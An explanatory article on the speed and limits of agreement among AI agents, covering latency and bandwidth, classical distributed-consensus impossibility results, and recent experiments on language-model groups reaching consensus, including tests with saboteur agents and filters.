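# How fast AI systems can reach agreement, and what limits their communication

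## What it means for AI systems to agree, and what sets the pace

AI systems coordinate when several running systems exchange information to bring their decisions, internal settings, beliefs or aims into line. The need for coordination has grown as people run more of these systems at once. A chatbot company runs thousands of copies of one program, each serving a different customer, and software firms use small teams of language models (programs that read and write text) to work on the same code. How fast the systems can agree depends partly on physics and partly on what they have to agree about.

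How fast AI systems agree matters for oversight because people supervise them at human speed. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, warns that people lose control of a process as the gap between its pace and theirs widens. Speed also matters for competition, because the first agent to react in a winner-take-all market, such as parts of finance, can take the whole gain.

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they usually stay fixed. An agent is a running AI system that receives information, sends messages and acts. An instance, or copy, is one of several running systems that started from the same parameters. An instance's context is the information it has before it at a given moment, such as the conversation so far, a document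 or its instructions. A thousand instances of one chatbot have identical parameters but different contexts. If a user tells one of them that a meeting has moved to Friday, the other 999 do not have that fact until they receive it in a message.

Engineers have long worked with distributed systems, which are sets of separate computers that work on one task. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a team of language models is such a system. Each agent works from its own context, sees only part of the task and learns about the rest from messages. Because all the agents work at the same time, one may act on information that another has just made out of date. Agents can also fail, as computers do when they crash or return corrupted results. A language model can stall, or state a falsehood that then spreads through the team. Mieczkowski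 and colleagues acknowledge that the likeness is imperfect. Ordinary computers exchange packets in a fixed format, whereas language models write to each other in natural language, which the receiver can misread.

### Four things that "agreement" can mean

Agents agree on a decision when they all settle on the same value or action. Three scheduling assistants, each working for a different person, agree once all three calendars show Tuesday at three o'clock. Computer scientists call this consensus. It requires all the non-faulty agents to end on one value, and a validity rule limits what that value may be, so that the assistants cannot agree on a slot that nobody proposed.

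AI systems agree on parameters when the numbers inside their networks are the same. For example, each phone can train its own copy of a keyboard's word-prediction model on what its owner types. A central server then averages the changes from many phones and sends every phone the same updated model.

Two agents agree in belief when they give the same probability to the same claim. Suppose one travel assistant has the weather report and another has the airline's messages. They may first put the chance of a late flight at 30% and 40%, then share their information and both rise to 60%, because each had evidence of a delay that the other lacked.

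Agents agree on goals when they make choices to achieve the same thing. For example, the route planners in two of a delivery firm's vans agree on goals if both minimise the firm's total fuel bill, but not if each minimises only its own van's fuel.

Systems can agree in one of these ways without agreeing in another. A buyer's bot and a seller's bot that settle on a price of 40 dollars have reached the same decision, but they have opposite goals. Two instances with identical parameters will give different odds on the late flight if only one of them has the weather report. The two van planners share a goal, but they may still send both vans down the same street because neither has the other's location.

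In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed goal coordination and memory sharing as separate advantages of digital minds, in a list that also appears in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He described a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the differing purposes of large human groups. He also imagined a billion copies that periodically synchronise their databases, so that every copy has what any copy learned in the previous hour. Between updates, the copies share a goal but not everything they have learned. Bostrom noted that direct memory transfer needs a standard format, so it would not work between just any two machines. The copy clan also depends on the goal being copied along with the program. This is only partly true of today's language models, because the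 instructions in the context also steer what an instance works towards, and two copies can argue for a tenant and a landlord in the same dispute.

### The time an exchange takes

Latency is the time a message takes to arrive. Bandwidth is how many bits a link carries per second. People mix the two up, partly because advertisements for "fast" internet mean bandwidth, but a lorry full of hard disks has enormous bandwidth and a latency of several hours. A round is one cycle in which every agent sends, receives and updates. With these terms, the time of an exchange is

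T = R × (c + L + b/B)

where R is the number of rounds, c the computing time each agent needs per round, L the latency, b the number of bits in a message and B the bandwidth. The last term, b/B, is the time the sender needs to push the whole message onto the link; L is how long the signal then travels.

Agents on opposite sides of the world might exchange five rounds of 10-kilobyte messages (80,000 bits, or roughly 1,700 words of English) over an ordinary link of 100 million bits per second. Each round includes a one-way delay of 100 milliseconds (ms) and 0.8 ms to push the message onto the link, so the network adds about half a second over the five rounds. If each agent needs 10 seconds to write its message, which would be fast for a language model producing that much text, the total is 5 × (10 + 0.1 + 0.0008), or about 50.5 seconds, and the network accounts for 1% of it. If each agent needs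 only 1 ms, the total is 5 × (0.001 + 0.1 + 0.0008), or about half a second, and the network accounts for 99% of it.

So the agents became 10,000 times faster and the exchange only about 100 times faster. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the general form:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that speeds up, s is how many times faster that share becomes, and S is the speed-up of the whole. Mieczkowski and colleagues apply the law to the division of labour, where p is the part of a job that several agents can do side by side and s is the number of agents. If half the job must happen in sequence, adding agents can at most double the speed. In the exchange above, p is 99%, the share of the time spent writing. Even agents that wrote instantly would finish only about 100 times faster than the ten-second ones.

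For people, the same formula gives a total that is mostly writing time. At 40 words a minute, a 1,700-word message takes over 40 minutes to type, so five rounds take about three and a half hours, not counting reading time. Agents that take ten seconds per round are already about 250 times faster, and none of that gain comes from the network, which is the same for both.

The formula simplifies a good deal. It assumes that the agents compute at the same time and wait for the slowest one, so c is the slowest agent's computing time. Congestion, overloaded routers and firewalls all add to latency (Brodsky, 2025, *It's Time To Learn About Latency*). An agent that must send separate copies of its message to a hundred others over one link has a hundred times as many bits to send.

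Bandwidth hardly mattered in the example because text is small, but it matters when AI systems send each other parameters. A model with 10 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, comes to 160 billion bits, which would take almost 27 minutes to send over the same link at 100 million bits per second. *Mindmeld*, a short post predicting that optical fibre links will let AI systems merge, puts the best fibre at up to 10 trillion bits per second, fast enough to send the model in 16 ms. It puts human speech at about 39 bits per second. Many people, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, have drawn this contrast between copies of a model that share weights and people who can only talk. But *Mindmeld* says the fibre figure is probably a wild overestimate for communication between AI systems, because the receiver also has to process what arrives, plausibly at a rate in the millions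 of bits per second.

*machine learning futures 6* (2016) makes the related claim that people compute far more than they can communicate, so most of their conclusions stay in their heads, while computers can pass on results at about the rate they compute them. This fits a program that outputs a table of numbers, but it fits a language model less well, because a large one performs billions of arithmetic operations for every word it writes. A team of such models that communicates only in text is therefore more like a group of people in this respect than the claim suggests. Sandberg adds a reason to expect some backlog of unsent data in machines generally. Bandwidth for internet users has grown by about 50% a year, slightly slower than computing power, so machines can generate data faster than they can send it.

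### The speed of light and the speed of thought

Engineers can keep cutting c and b/B for a long time. Sandberg estimates that the switches in current computers are about five orders of magnitude slower than physics allows, and that bandwidth is also far from its limit. But signals already travel at or near the speed of light, so latency over a given distance can't fall much further.

Light travels at about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum. Glass slows it to about two-thirds of this, or roughly 200,000 km per second in fibre. *Propagation Delay* (Leinen, 2006) gives the resulting delays as 5 microseconds for 1 km, 5 ms for 1,000 km and 50 ms for 10,000 km. The far side of the Earth is about 20,000 km away along the surface, so a message through fibre takes at least 100 ms to get there, and the sender cannot have a reply in under 200 ms. Radio would be quicker but needs a line of sight. Real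 cables have longer delays than these minimums because their routes are indirect. Land cables follow railways, highways and pipelines, and undersea cables, as Brodsky explains, bend around fishing grounds, anchorages and earthquake zones.

People on a telephone call use the same fibre, so AI agents have no advantage over them in signal travel time. Bostrom's well-known comparison concerns communication within a single mind, where nerve signals travel at 120 metres per second or less and electronic parts can communicate at the speed of light. For any two parts of a brain to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 ms, the brain must be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres. An electronic system could meet the same requirement at the size of a dwarf planet. The comparison helps estimate how large one machine mind could be, but it is of very little use for estimating how fast two of them on different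 continents could settle a question.

For a mind that thinks faster than a human one, the same delay costs more thinking. Bostrom illustrated this with a falling teacup, in a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, quotes: to a mind running at 10,000 times human speed, the cup would take several hours to reach the carpet. (From table height it falls for about 0.4 seconds, so a little over an hour is nearer the mark.) The sum is simply the delay multiplied by the speed-up. Here it is for one-way messages through fibre:

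| Distance | Actual delay | As felt at 1,000 times human speed | As felt at 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 5 microseconds | 5 ms | 5 seconds |
| 1,000 km | 5 ms | 5 seconds | 83 minutes |
| 10,000 km | 50 ms | 50 seconds | 14 hours |
| 20,000 km | 100 ms | 100 seconds | 28 hours |

*Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* estimates that a signal's round trip to the other side of the Earth would take three subjective days for a mind sped up a million-fold, which is about right once the detours of real cables are included. The fast mind gets its answer at the same moment as a slow one would, but it loses more thinking time while it waits, unless it has other work to do, and it has a stronger reason to decide alone. Five rounds of consultation across the planet would take nearly six subjective days, even counting only the one-way delays.

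One remedy for signal delay is to move closer together. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, imagines a society of brain emulations, or "ems", which are software copies of particular human brains. He calculates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed must be within 15 km of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. The figure follows from his rule that the signal delay should be shorter than the reaction time. Light covers the 30 km there and back in a tenth of a millisecond, which such an em would feel as a tenth of a second. Partly for this reason, he expects ems to crowd into a few dense cities, with many of the faster ones near the centre. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* applies a similar measure to whole cultures, and argues that human cultures have lately tended to converge because ideas now travel fast enough relative to the speed of thought. By that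 measure, cultures would tend to diverge again if thought sped up but signals did not.

In the worked example, placing the one-millisecond agents in a single building, with a kilometre of fibre between them, cuts the time for five rounds from half a second to about 9 ms. Latency then adds almost nothing to the total, and putting the bits onto the link takes nearly as long as the agents' computation.

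Agents that cannot move can still try to use fewer rounds, and how many they can save depends on the problem. In Sandberg's example, one processor needs about N steps to add N numbers, but N processors need only about log N, because they can add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, until one total remains. A thousand agents holding one number each could find their total in ten rounds this way, and a million agents in twenty. They could instead all report to one central agent in a single round, but that agent would have to receive every message, and one slow agent, a "straggler", could hold up the rest. Mieczkowski and colleagues expect stragglers to delay teams without a centre less, but they also expect those teams to send more messages and make more conflicting edits. Extra agents do not reduce the number of steps when each step needs the result of the one before, as in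 calculating the paths of three bodies under gravity. Agreement on a single decision has its own minimum number of rounds when some of the agents may crash or lie.

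## Agreeing on one decision: what distributed computing proves

For the three scheduling assistants, consensus requires agreement on one slot and validity, which here means that a non-faulty assistant proposed it. Lecture slides from the University of Rochester, *The Impossibility of Asynchronous Consensus*, list a third condition, termination, which means that every non-faulty agent must decide in finite time. Any two of these are easy to meet without the third. Assistants that always answer "Tuesday" meet agreement and termination, but they fail validity if no non-faulty assistant proposed Tuesday. Assistants that never answer meet agreement and validity but not termination.

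When nothing fails, the three conditions are easy to meet together too. The assistants exchange proposals and all apply the same rule, such as taking the earliest slot. Faults make this harder, and there are two main kinds. A crashed agent stops and sends nothing more, possibly partway through a round, after sending its proposal to only some of the others. A Byzantine agent may do anything, including telling one agent Tuesday and another Thursday. It need not intend to deceive. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), whose story of treacherous generals gave these faults their name, describes a faulty component that puts a weak signal on a wire, which some computers read as a 0 and others as a 1.

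Timing also matters. A synchronous network has known limits on how long a message can take and how slowly an agent can run, so silence beyond those limits proves a fault. An asynchronous network has no such limits.

### One liar among three agents

Suppose the network is synchronous and one of three agents, A, B and C, may be lying. In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) asked when the honest agents can all build the same list of everyone's proposals, with each honest agent's true proposal on it. If they then apply the same rule to that list, they must reach the same decision.

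C tells A "Tuesday", and B tells A that C said "Thursday". B may be lying about what C said, in which case C is honest and A must write down Tuesday. Or C may have told them different things. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it must write down Tuesday in both. Likewise, B heard "Thursday" from C and hears from A that C said "Tuesday", so B must write down Thursday. If C is the liar, A and B are both honest but now have different lists.

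Exchanging more messages doesn't help, because C can keep supporting both stories. Pease and colleagues proved that three agents fail even with an unlimited number of rounds. According to a later note on their work, people had generally assumed until then that three computers could cope with one of them being faulty.

In general, tolerating f Byzantine agents requires at least 3f + 1 agents in total. Lamport and colleagues prove this from the three-agent case, where agreement is impossible if one agent is Byzantine. Suppose a procedure worked for 3f agents, f of them Byzantine. Three agents could then run it by each simulating f of the 3f agents. A single Byzantine agent among the three would control only f simulated agents, which the procedure tolerates, so the three could reach agreement. That contradicts the three-agent result, so no such procedure exists.

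Four agents are enough to reach agreement when one of them is a liar, and they need two rounds. In the first round they exchange proposals, and in the second they pass on what they heard. Each agent then has three reports of every other agent's proposal, one direct and two relayed, and writes down the majority value, or a fixed default if all three differ. When the proposer is honest, its own report matches the one relayed by the other honest agent, so they outvote the liar. When the proposer is the liar, the three honest agents relay faithfully, so they all have the same three reports and write down the same value.

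Larger groups need more rounds of relaying, and the number of reports in the original procedure grows quickly. Reliably getting one agent's proposal to the rest takes 9 reports with four agents and one liar, 156 with seven agents and two liars, and 3,609 with ten agents and three liars. Later procedures need far fewer reports.

Lamport and colleagues show that accepting a rough answer does not reduce the number of agents needed. The 3f + 1 threshold still applies if the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of each other, because if fewer generals could do that, they could also send an exact order. They would use one o'clock to mean "attack" and two o'clock to mean "retreat", and ask a colleague whenever the time fell in between.

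Digital signatures help. Suppose C must sign its messages with a signature nobody can forge. If C sends A and B conflicting messages, they can show each other what they received, see C's signature on both, and conclude that C lied. They then write down the default. B can no longer misreport what C said. For synchronous networks with signatures, Lamport and colleagues found a procedure that works for any number of agents and liars. A group that then takes a majority vote still needs 2f + 1 agents, or the liars could outvote the rest.

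### Why it takes f + 1 rounds

Signatures reduce the number of agents needed, but not the number of rounds. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, gives the theorem for plain crashes: in a synchronous network, any procedure that tolerates f crashes among at least f + 2 agents has some run that lasts at least f + 1 rounds. The bound also applies to Byzantine agents, since they can crash too.

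Four agents, of which up to two may crash, plan to choose the earliest time that anyone proposes. The first agent proposes Monday, and the others propose later days. In round one, the first agent tells the second about Monday and crashes before telling the others. In round two, the second agent tells the third and crashes before telling the fourth. After two rounds, only the third agent of the two survivors has heard of Monday, so they need another round to share it. With three rounds and at most two crashes, at least one round has no crashes, and in that round every remaining agent receives all the proposals that any of them has heard.

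This example rules out only one procedure. To rule out the rest, the standard proof links a run in which every agent proposes 0 to a run in which every agent proposes 1, through a long chain of intermediate runs. Adjacent runs are so similar that at least one surviving agent can't tell them apart and must decide the same way in both. With only f rounds, such a chain always exists, so the first and last runs would have to end in the same decision, which breaks validity.

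A group that has to tolerate ten lying agents therefore needs 11 rounds in the worst case and, without signatures, 31 agents. Signal travel alone for those 11 rounds takes 1.1 seconds over fibre to the far side of the Earth, or 55 microseconds inside one building with a kilometre of fibre between agents. But the worst case requires a failure in nearly every round. If nothing fails, a well-designed procedure can finish in two rounds. Random choices can also bring the expected number of rounds down to a constant, as Decentralized Thoughts notes, although a run of f + 1 rounds remains possible.

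Waiting for silent agents often takes longer than the rounds themselves. An agent detects a crash by waiting for a timeout, T, long enough for even the slowest healthy agent to answer. Lynch, Stockmeyer and colleagues (1991) studied agents whose speeds vary within known limits. The obvious method may wait for a full timeout in every round, which takes (f + 1) × T, where f is the number of possible crashes. Their method waits for at most one timeout and takes about 2fδ + T, where δ is the longest actual message delay in that run. With three possible crashes, a timeout of 10 seconds and real delays of 0.1 seconds, this cuts the worst case from 40 seconds to about 10.6. This matters for language models because their response times vary a great deal.

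### Agents that can't all talk directly

So far, every agent could send messages directly to every other. In a larger network, messages often have to pass through intermediaries. The diameter D of a network is the number of links between its two most distant agents. A fully connected group has a diameter of 1, a hundred agents around one central agent have a diameter of 2, and a hundred agents in a line have a diameter of 99.

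Consensus takes a number of rounds roughly proportional to D even when no agent fails. Suppose agents are arranged in a line, and the left half propose 0 while the right half propose 1. After fewer than D/2 rounds, the agent at the left end has heard only zeros. It can't rule out that everyone proposed 0, so it must decide 0. The agent at the right end must decide 1 for the same reason, so the two disagree. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a set of coordination tests for language models, allows 2D + 1 rounds for tasks that involve the whole network, so that every pair of agents has time to exchange information.

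Faults add more rounds. With signed messages, Lamport and colleagues' algorithm needs f + d rounds, where d is the diameter of the network without the liars. For crashes, *Synchronous t-resilient Consensus in Arbitrary Graphs* gives a procedure whose number of rounds depends on the network's radius, adjusted for all the ways agents might crash. The radius is the distance from the most central agent to the agent farthest from it, and it is enough because the other agents can adopt the central agent's value.

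Without signatures, the number of liars a network can tolerate also depends on its layout. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, restate the classical condition that f must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the number of agents that must be removed to cut the network in two. Two distant agents then have at least 2f + 1 separate routes between them. The liars can corrupt f of these, and the other f + 1 still form a majority. These conditions guarantee only that a working procedure exists, and Anand and Pappas found that language models often fail to agree even when they hold.

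### When there is no deadline

On the open internet, nobody can promise that a message will arrive within a fixed time. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic procedure can guarantee consensus in a fully asynchronous network if even one agent might crash.

Their assumptions are generous in that no agent lies and every message arrives intact and exactly once, though possibly after a very long delay. The agents only have to choose between 0 and 1, and it is enough if one of them eventually decides. But they have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a crash, so a crashed agent looks just like a slow one. If the others wait for it, they may wait forever, and if they go ahead, it may turn out to be alive and to have decided differently.

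A situation is bivalent if both decisions are still possible, and the proof shows that unlucky delays can keep it bivalent forever. First, some starting situation must be bivalent. Suppose the starting proposals always fixed the outcome. Then there would be two sets of proposals that differed in only one agent's proposal but led to different decisions. If that agent crashed before sending anything, the others couldn't tell the two cases apart and would have to decide the same way in both, which contradicts the assumption that the decisions differ.

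Next, Fischer and colleagues show that from any bivalent situation, the next message due can always arrive, perhaps after some others, with both decisions still possible. If it couldn't, there would be a critical point where the order of two events fixed the decision. If the events happened to two different agents, their order would make no difference, because neither agent would have heard from the other in between. If both happened to the same agent, the others would have to be able to decide without it, since it might have crashed, and then they couldn't know which event came first. So the agents can go on forever without deciding, even if every message arrives and no agent crashes.

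Fischer and colleagues noted that this doesn't make consensus impossible in practice, since the endless run occurs only if the unlucky delays never stop. They also gave a procedure that works if more than half the agents are running at the start and none crash after that, so the difficulty comes from crashes partway through.

Randomness is one way around the theorem. Agents that are evenly split can flip coins to choose their next proposals, and eventually enough of the coins match. If ten agents flip independently, all ten match about once in 512 attempts. If they can all see the same coin, they match every time, and the coin only has to land on a value that doesn't conflict with a decision some agent has already made. The agents decide with probability 1, although no fixed number of rounds is certain to be enough.

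Most practical systems instead rely on partial synchrony, which Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) introduced in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. Under partial synchrony, message delay and agent speed have limits, but either the agents don't know those limits or the limits hold only after some unknown time. The paper's procedures never produce conflicting decisions, no matter how unreliable the network is, and they reach a decision once the network has been reliable for long enough. A service built this way may stall for a while, but different parts of it won't give users conflicting answers.

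This safety needs more agents. Tolerating f crashes takes 2f + 1 agents, because each decision needs the support of a majority, and two majorities always share a member. Tolerating f Byzantine agents takes 3f + 1, even with signatures. An agent can't wait for more than n − f replies out of n, since f agents may never answer. Two groups of n − f share at least n − 2f members, and that number must exceed f to guarantee that at least one of them is honest. This safety also takes more time. Dutta and Guerraoui proved in *The Inherent Price of Indulgence* that consensus procedures which tolerate false suspicions of a crash need f + 2 rounds, one more than the usual bound, even in runs where every message arrives on time.

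### The CAP theorem

A related result, the CAP theorem, is that no system storing the same data on several machines can guarantee all three of consistency (every reader gets the latest version), availability (every working machine answers every request) and partition tolerance (the system carries on when the network splits into parts that can't reach each other). Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved it two years later.

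Suppose a booking agent in London and another in Sydney each have a copy of an airline's seat list, and the cable between them fails. A customer in each city asks for the last seat. If both agents answer from their own copies, they may sell the seat twice. If one refuses until the cable works again, the system is no longer available in that city. No algorithm can remove this problem, because neither agent can find out what the other has sold while the cable is down.

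Designers cannot prevent every network split, so they have to choose what a system does during one. This is why "choose two out of three", as people sometimes summarise the theorem, is misleading. During a split, a bank might refuse some withdrawals, while a shop might accept every order and apologise to a few customers later. People who train one model on machines in several places face the same choice.

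### Two generals and a messenger

A harder kind of coordination requires agents to act at the same moment. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals camp on opposite hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They have no plan in advance and can communicate only by a messenger, who may be captured.

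General A sends "attack at dawn" but won't attack without a reply, because the message may not have arrived. B receives it and replies, but B knows that A is waiting for the reply and can't be sure it arrived either. A would have to confirm the reply, B would have to confirm the confirmation, and so on. Suppose some finite number of delivered messages were enough. The general who sent the last one would attack without knowing whether it arrived. The other general would therefore have to attack whether or not it arrived, so the last message was unnecessary. The same reasoning removes the message before it, and eventually all of them. But without any messages, the generals have no plan and don't attack. So no procedure that prevents a general from attacking alone can ever lead to an attack, even if every message arrives.

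The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses use a puzzle to show that these extra levels matter. Two children, Alice and Bob, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that somebody is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud. Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both say no. When he asks again, both say yes, because each has worked out that the other would have said yes the first time if they had seen a clean forehead. Telling each child privately wouldn't have helped.

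Halpern and Moses prove that generals must have common knowledge of an attack to be certain of attacking together. They also prove that when messages may get lost, exchanging them cannot create common knowledge. Each delivered message adds at most one level of "A knows that B knows", and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels.

The second result also holds if every message is sure to arrive but can take any amount of time. Even a tiny uncertainty about the delay prevents common knowledge. Suppose a message between two agents arrives either at once or exactly one millisecond later, and neither agent can tell which. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" then takes another millisecond, so the agents reach a thousand levels after a second but never reach common knowledge. If the message always took exactly one millisecond, they would have common knowledge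 one millisecond after it was sent.

Strictly speaking, this means that people in a room can't gain common knowledge of anything new either, since they don't all understand a sentence at exactly the same instant. People still coordinate, because few tasks need perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses define weaker kinds of knowledge that are enough for looser timing:

| What the agents must do | Knowledge they need | A network that can provide it |
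|---|---|---|
| Act at the same instant | Common knowledge | Delays are exact, or delays have a limit and all agents share a perfect clock |
| Act within a short interval of each other | Common knowledge "within ε", where ε is the interval | Each message reaches everyone within an interval of ε |
| Act at the same reading on their own clocks | Timestamped common knowledge | Delays and clock differences both have known limits |
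| All act sooner or later | Eventual common knowledge | Every message arrives eventually |

Consensus is usually possible where a coordinated attack isn't, because the agents have to make the same decision but don't have to make it at the same moment. However, Halpern and Moses show that with unreliable messengers, the generals can't guarantee even that if one attacks, the other eventually will. They can make this likely enough for most purposes by sending more messengers. If each messenger has a 10% chance of capture, independently of the others, then sending ten with the same order leaves a one in ten billion chance that none gets through.

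### Would smarter agents escape these limits?

AI systems much cleverer than people would still face these limits, because the proofs apply even to perfect reasoners. Each proof describes two situations in which an agent has received exactly the same information but would need to act differently. For example, A receives the same messages from B and C whichever of the two is lying, so A can't work out who the liar is, however long it thinks. Fischer and colleagues allow each agent unlimited memory, and Halpern and Moses count an agent as knowing everything that follows from its information, whether or not it could work it out.

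Intelligence can even make agreement harder. Digital signatures are secure only because forging them takes more computation than a liar can manage, and a clever enough liar might find a faster way to forge them.

What AI systems can do is change the assumptions. Copies of one program seem to have an obvious advantage, since two copies that run the same deterministic code on the same input will reach the same answer without exchanging a word. But the agents in these proofs already follow a procedure they all know. They get stuck because they have different inputs, and copies with different contexts have different inputs too. (Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so even the same input may not give the same answer.)

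Shared code is more useful against agents that lie. If agents can be sure that they all run the same honest program, they only have to allow for crashes, so a smaller group can tolerate the same number of faults. The risk is that a flaw in the shared program, or a trick that works on one copy, may affect every agent at once. In a group of 31, the 3f + 1 rule protects against at most ten faulty members.

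A shared clock helps too, because at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without any message. If messages also arrive within a known time limit, a sender can timestamp a message, and its arrival becomes common knowledge once the limit has passed.

The most powerful change is to plan ahead. *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out that the generals' problem assumes they start with no plan of attack. Generals who had agreed the week before to attack on Friday at dawn wouldn't need a messenger. Halpern and Moses note that agents can have common knowledge by belonging to a community (all licensed drivers know what a red light means, and know that the others know it too), and that designers can give machines such knowledge before the machines join a system. Copies of one model could start with far more agreed plans than two human generals could memorise.

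But a plan covers only what its makers foresaw. Suppose that on Thursday night General A sees enemy reinforcements arrive and wants to call off the attack. A has to send a messenger, and if the messenger doesn't get through, B may attack alone at dawn.

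## How well and how fast language-model agents agree

The agents in the proofs all follow a procedure they know in advance. A language model usually gets only a description of its task in ordinary words, and has to work out how to agree during the discussion. Researchers have tested how well this works in groups of 2 to 100 agents.

### Settling on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave every agent in a group a random whole number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one. No agent had a stake in which number was chosen. In each round, every agent sent all the others a number and a short reason for it, then voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It counted as a success only if all the honest agents then had the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

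When no agent lies, ordinary code can solve this in one round with a fixed rule, such as taking the lowest number. Language models succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs without saboteurs, and most failures were groups that ran out of time while still talking. Each group had 4, 8 or 16 agents, all running the same small model from the open Qwen3 family. Groups using the 14-billion-parameter version succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the 8-billion-parameter version. Success also fell as groups grew, from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

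A likely reason is that the agents had no shared rule for choosing a number. Their instructions were to look for the number most agents were proposing, but sixteen random starting numbers rarely contain a majority. Choosing the lowest, middle or most common number would work if every agent used the same rule. Neighbours that follow different rules will keep choosing different numbers.

Warning agents about possible saboteurs made them less likely to agree, even though all the agents were honest. With the larger model, groups succeeded in 75.4% of runs when told that everyone was honest, but in only 59.1% when warned that saboteurs might be present. The warned groups also took about twice as long to agree.

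Berdoz and his co-authors then added between one and four real saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. Even one made the success rate collapse. The groups usually failed because the honest agents didn't settle on any number, which is a failure of termination in the terms of the consensus proofs. They rarely settled on a bad number. These saboteurs were weaker than the Byzantine agents in the proofs, because they had to send everyone the same message. Groups with up to three saboteurs also met the 3f + 1 threshold, so a procedure existed that would have worked for them.

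Anand and Pappas supplied part of such a procedure. They ran a similar game with 15 honest agents on a very small model, Llama-3.2-3B, and put a simple filter in front of each agent. If the group had to withstand four saboteurs, the filter removed the four highest and four lowest numbers before the model read the rest. Filtered groups agreed in nearly every trial. Unfiltered groups with six saboteurs failed in all ten trials, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

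The filter also helped groups with no saboteurs. Removing six numbers from each end raised their success rate from 60% to 100%, in ten trials with the filter and ten without. Each agent was left with only about three numbers from the middle of the range, so the agents had little to disagree about. The trials with saboteurs were an easy test of the filter, because the saboteurs always pushed towards 0 or 50, and the filter removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas point out that a cleverer saboteur could get past it by proposing numbers inside the honest range.

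Larger models do better when the choice is simpler. In Grötschla and colleagues' consensus task, networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents had to all choose 0 or all choose 1, and each agent could message only its direct neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two strong models from the first half of 2025, solved every instance, while the weaker Llama 4 Scout solved 67%.

Copies of one model may find consensus easier if they all lean towards the same value. They lose that advantage when they have to differ. In another task, each agent had to pick a group that none of its neighbours had picked, as when a team divides up roles. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 62% of these instances, compared with 99% for consensus. In the transcripts, agents settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, or followed their own strategy without telling their neighbours. Grötschla and colleagues also tested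 the cheaper Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of up to 100 agents. With 100 agents, success fell to nearly zero on every task, including consensus.

### Waiting for the slowest agent

Agents that do agree usually need few rounds. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, 2025) had GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 answer questions, read each other's reasoning and answer again until they agreed. The last column below is the number of rounds multiplied by the time the slowest model took per round.

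| Problems | Average rounds to agree | Fastest model, per round | Slowest model, per round | Total if all wait for the slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 2.0 | 1.3 seconds | 15.2 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Exam questions across many subjects (MMLU) | 2.3 | 2.5 seconds | 45.0 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 4.1 | 5.8 seconds | 370.6 seconds | 25 minutes |

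Nearly all of this time is computation. Even if the three models had been on opposite sides of the Earth, signal travel would have added less than half a second to the 25 minutes. The AIME, an American school competition, gives contestants three hours for 15 problems, an average of 12 minutes each. So a group of these models that waited for its slowest member could take about twice as long to agree on an answer as a contestant has to find one.

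Removing the slowest model from the group wouldn't solve the problem, because which model was slowest varied from round to round. On the school problems, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in 50% of rounds, GPT-5-mini in 42% and Gemini in 8%.

Ruan and colleagues use a coordinating program that counts answers as they come in. Once two of the three agents have given the same answer in two consecutive rounds, the program accepts it and cancels any work still in progress. They tested this on GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and compared it with a standard system that waits for every agent and runs for a set number of rounds. The average time fell from 49.2 to 8.0 seconds on school problems, and from 543.6 to 198.8 seconds on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. In tests on smaller models, the quicker method lowered accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

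Larger groups were not much slower under this system. Going from three to seven copies of Qwen3-8B raised the average time on competition problems from 99.9 to 127.7 seconds. The same small model did very badly at settling on a number, but here a program collected the answers and declared the result, so the agents didn't have to work out when they were done. The problems also had right answers, which gave agents working separately a reason to reach the same answer.

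### Fast agreement and correct agreement

Agents can agree quickly on a wrong answer. In an example from Ruan and colleagues, two agents answer 17 to a problem and a third answers 13, which is correct. A system that accepted the first majority would return 17. If the agents first read each other's reasoning, one of the two that answered 17 finds its mistake, and 13 becomes the majority answer.

Waiting one more round catches many such errors. On school problems, accepting the first agreement gave 85% accuracy, while requiring the same answer in two consecutive rounds gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds took longer without improving accuracy.

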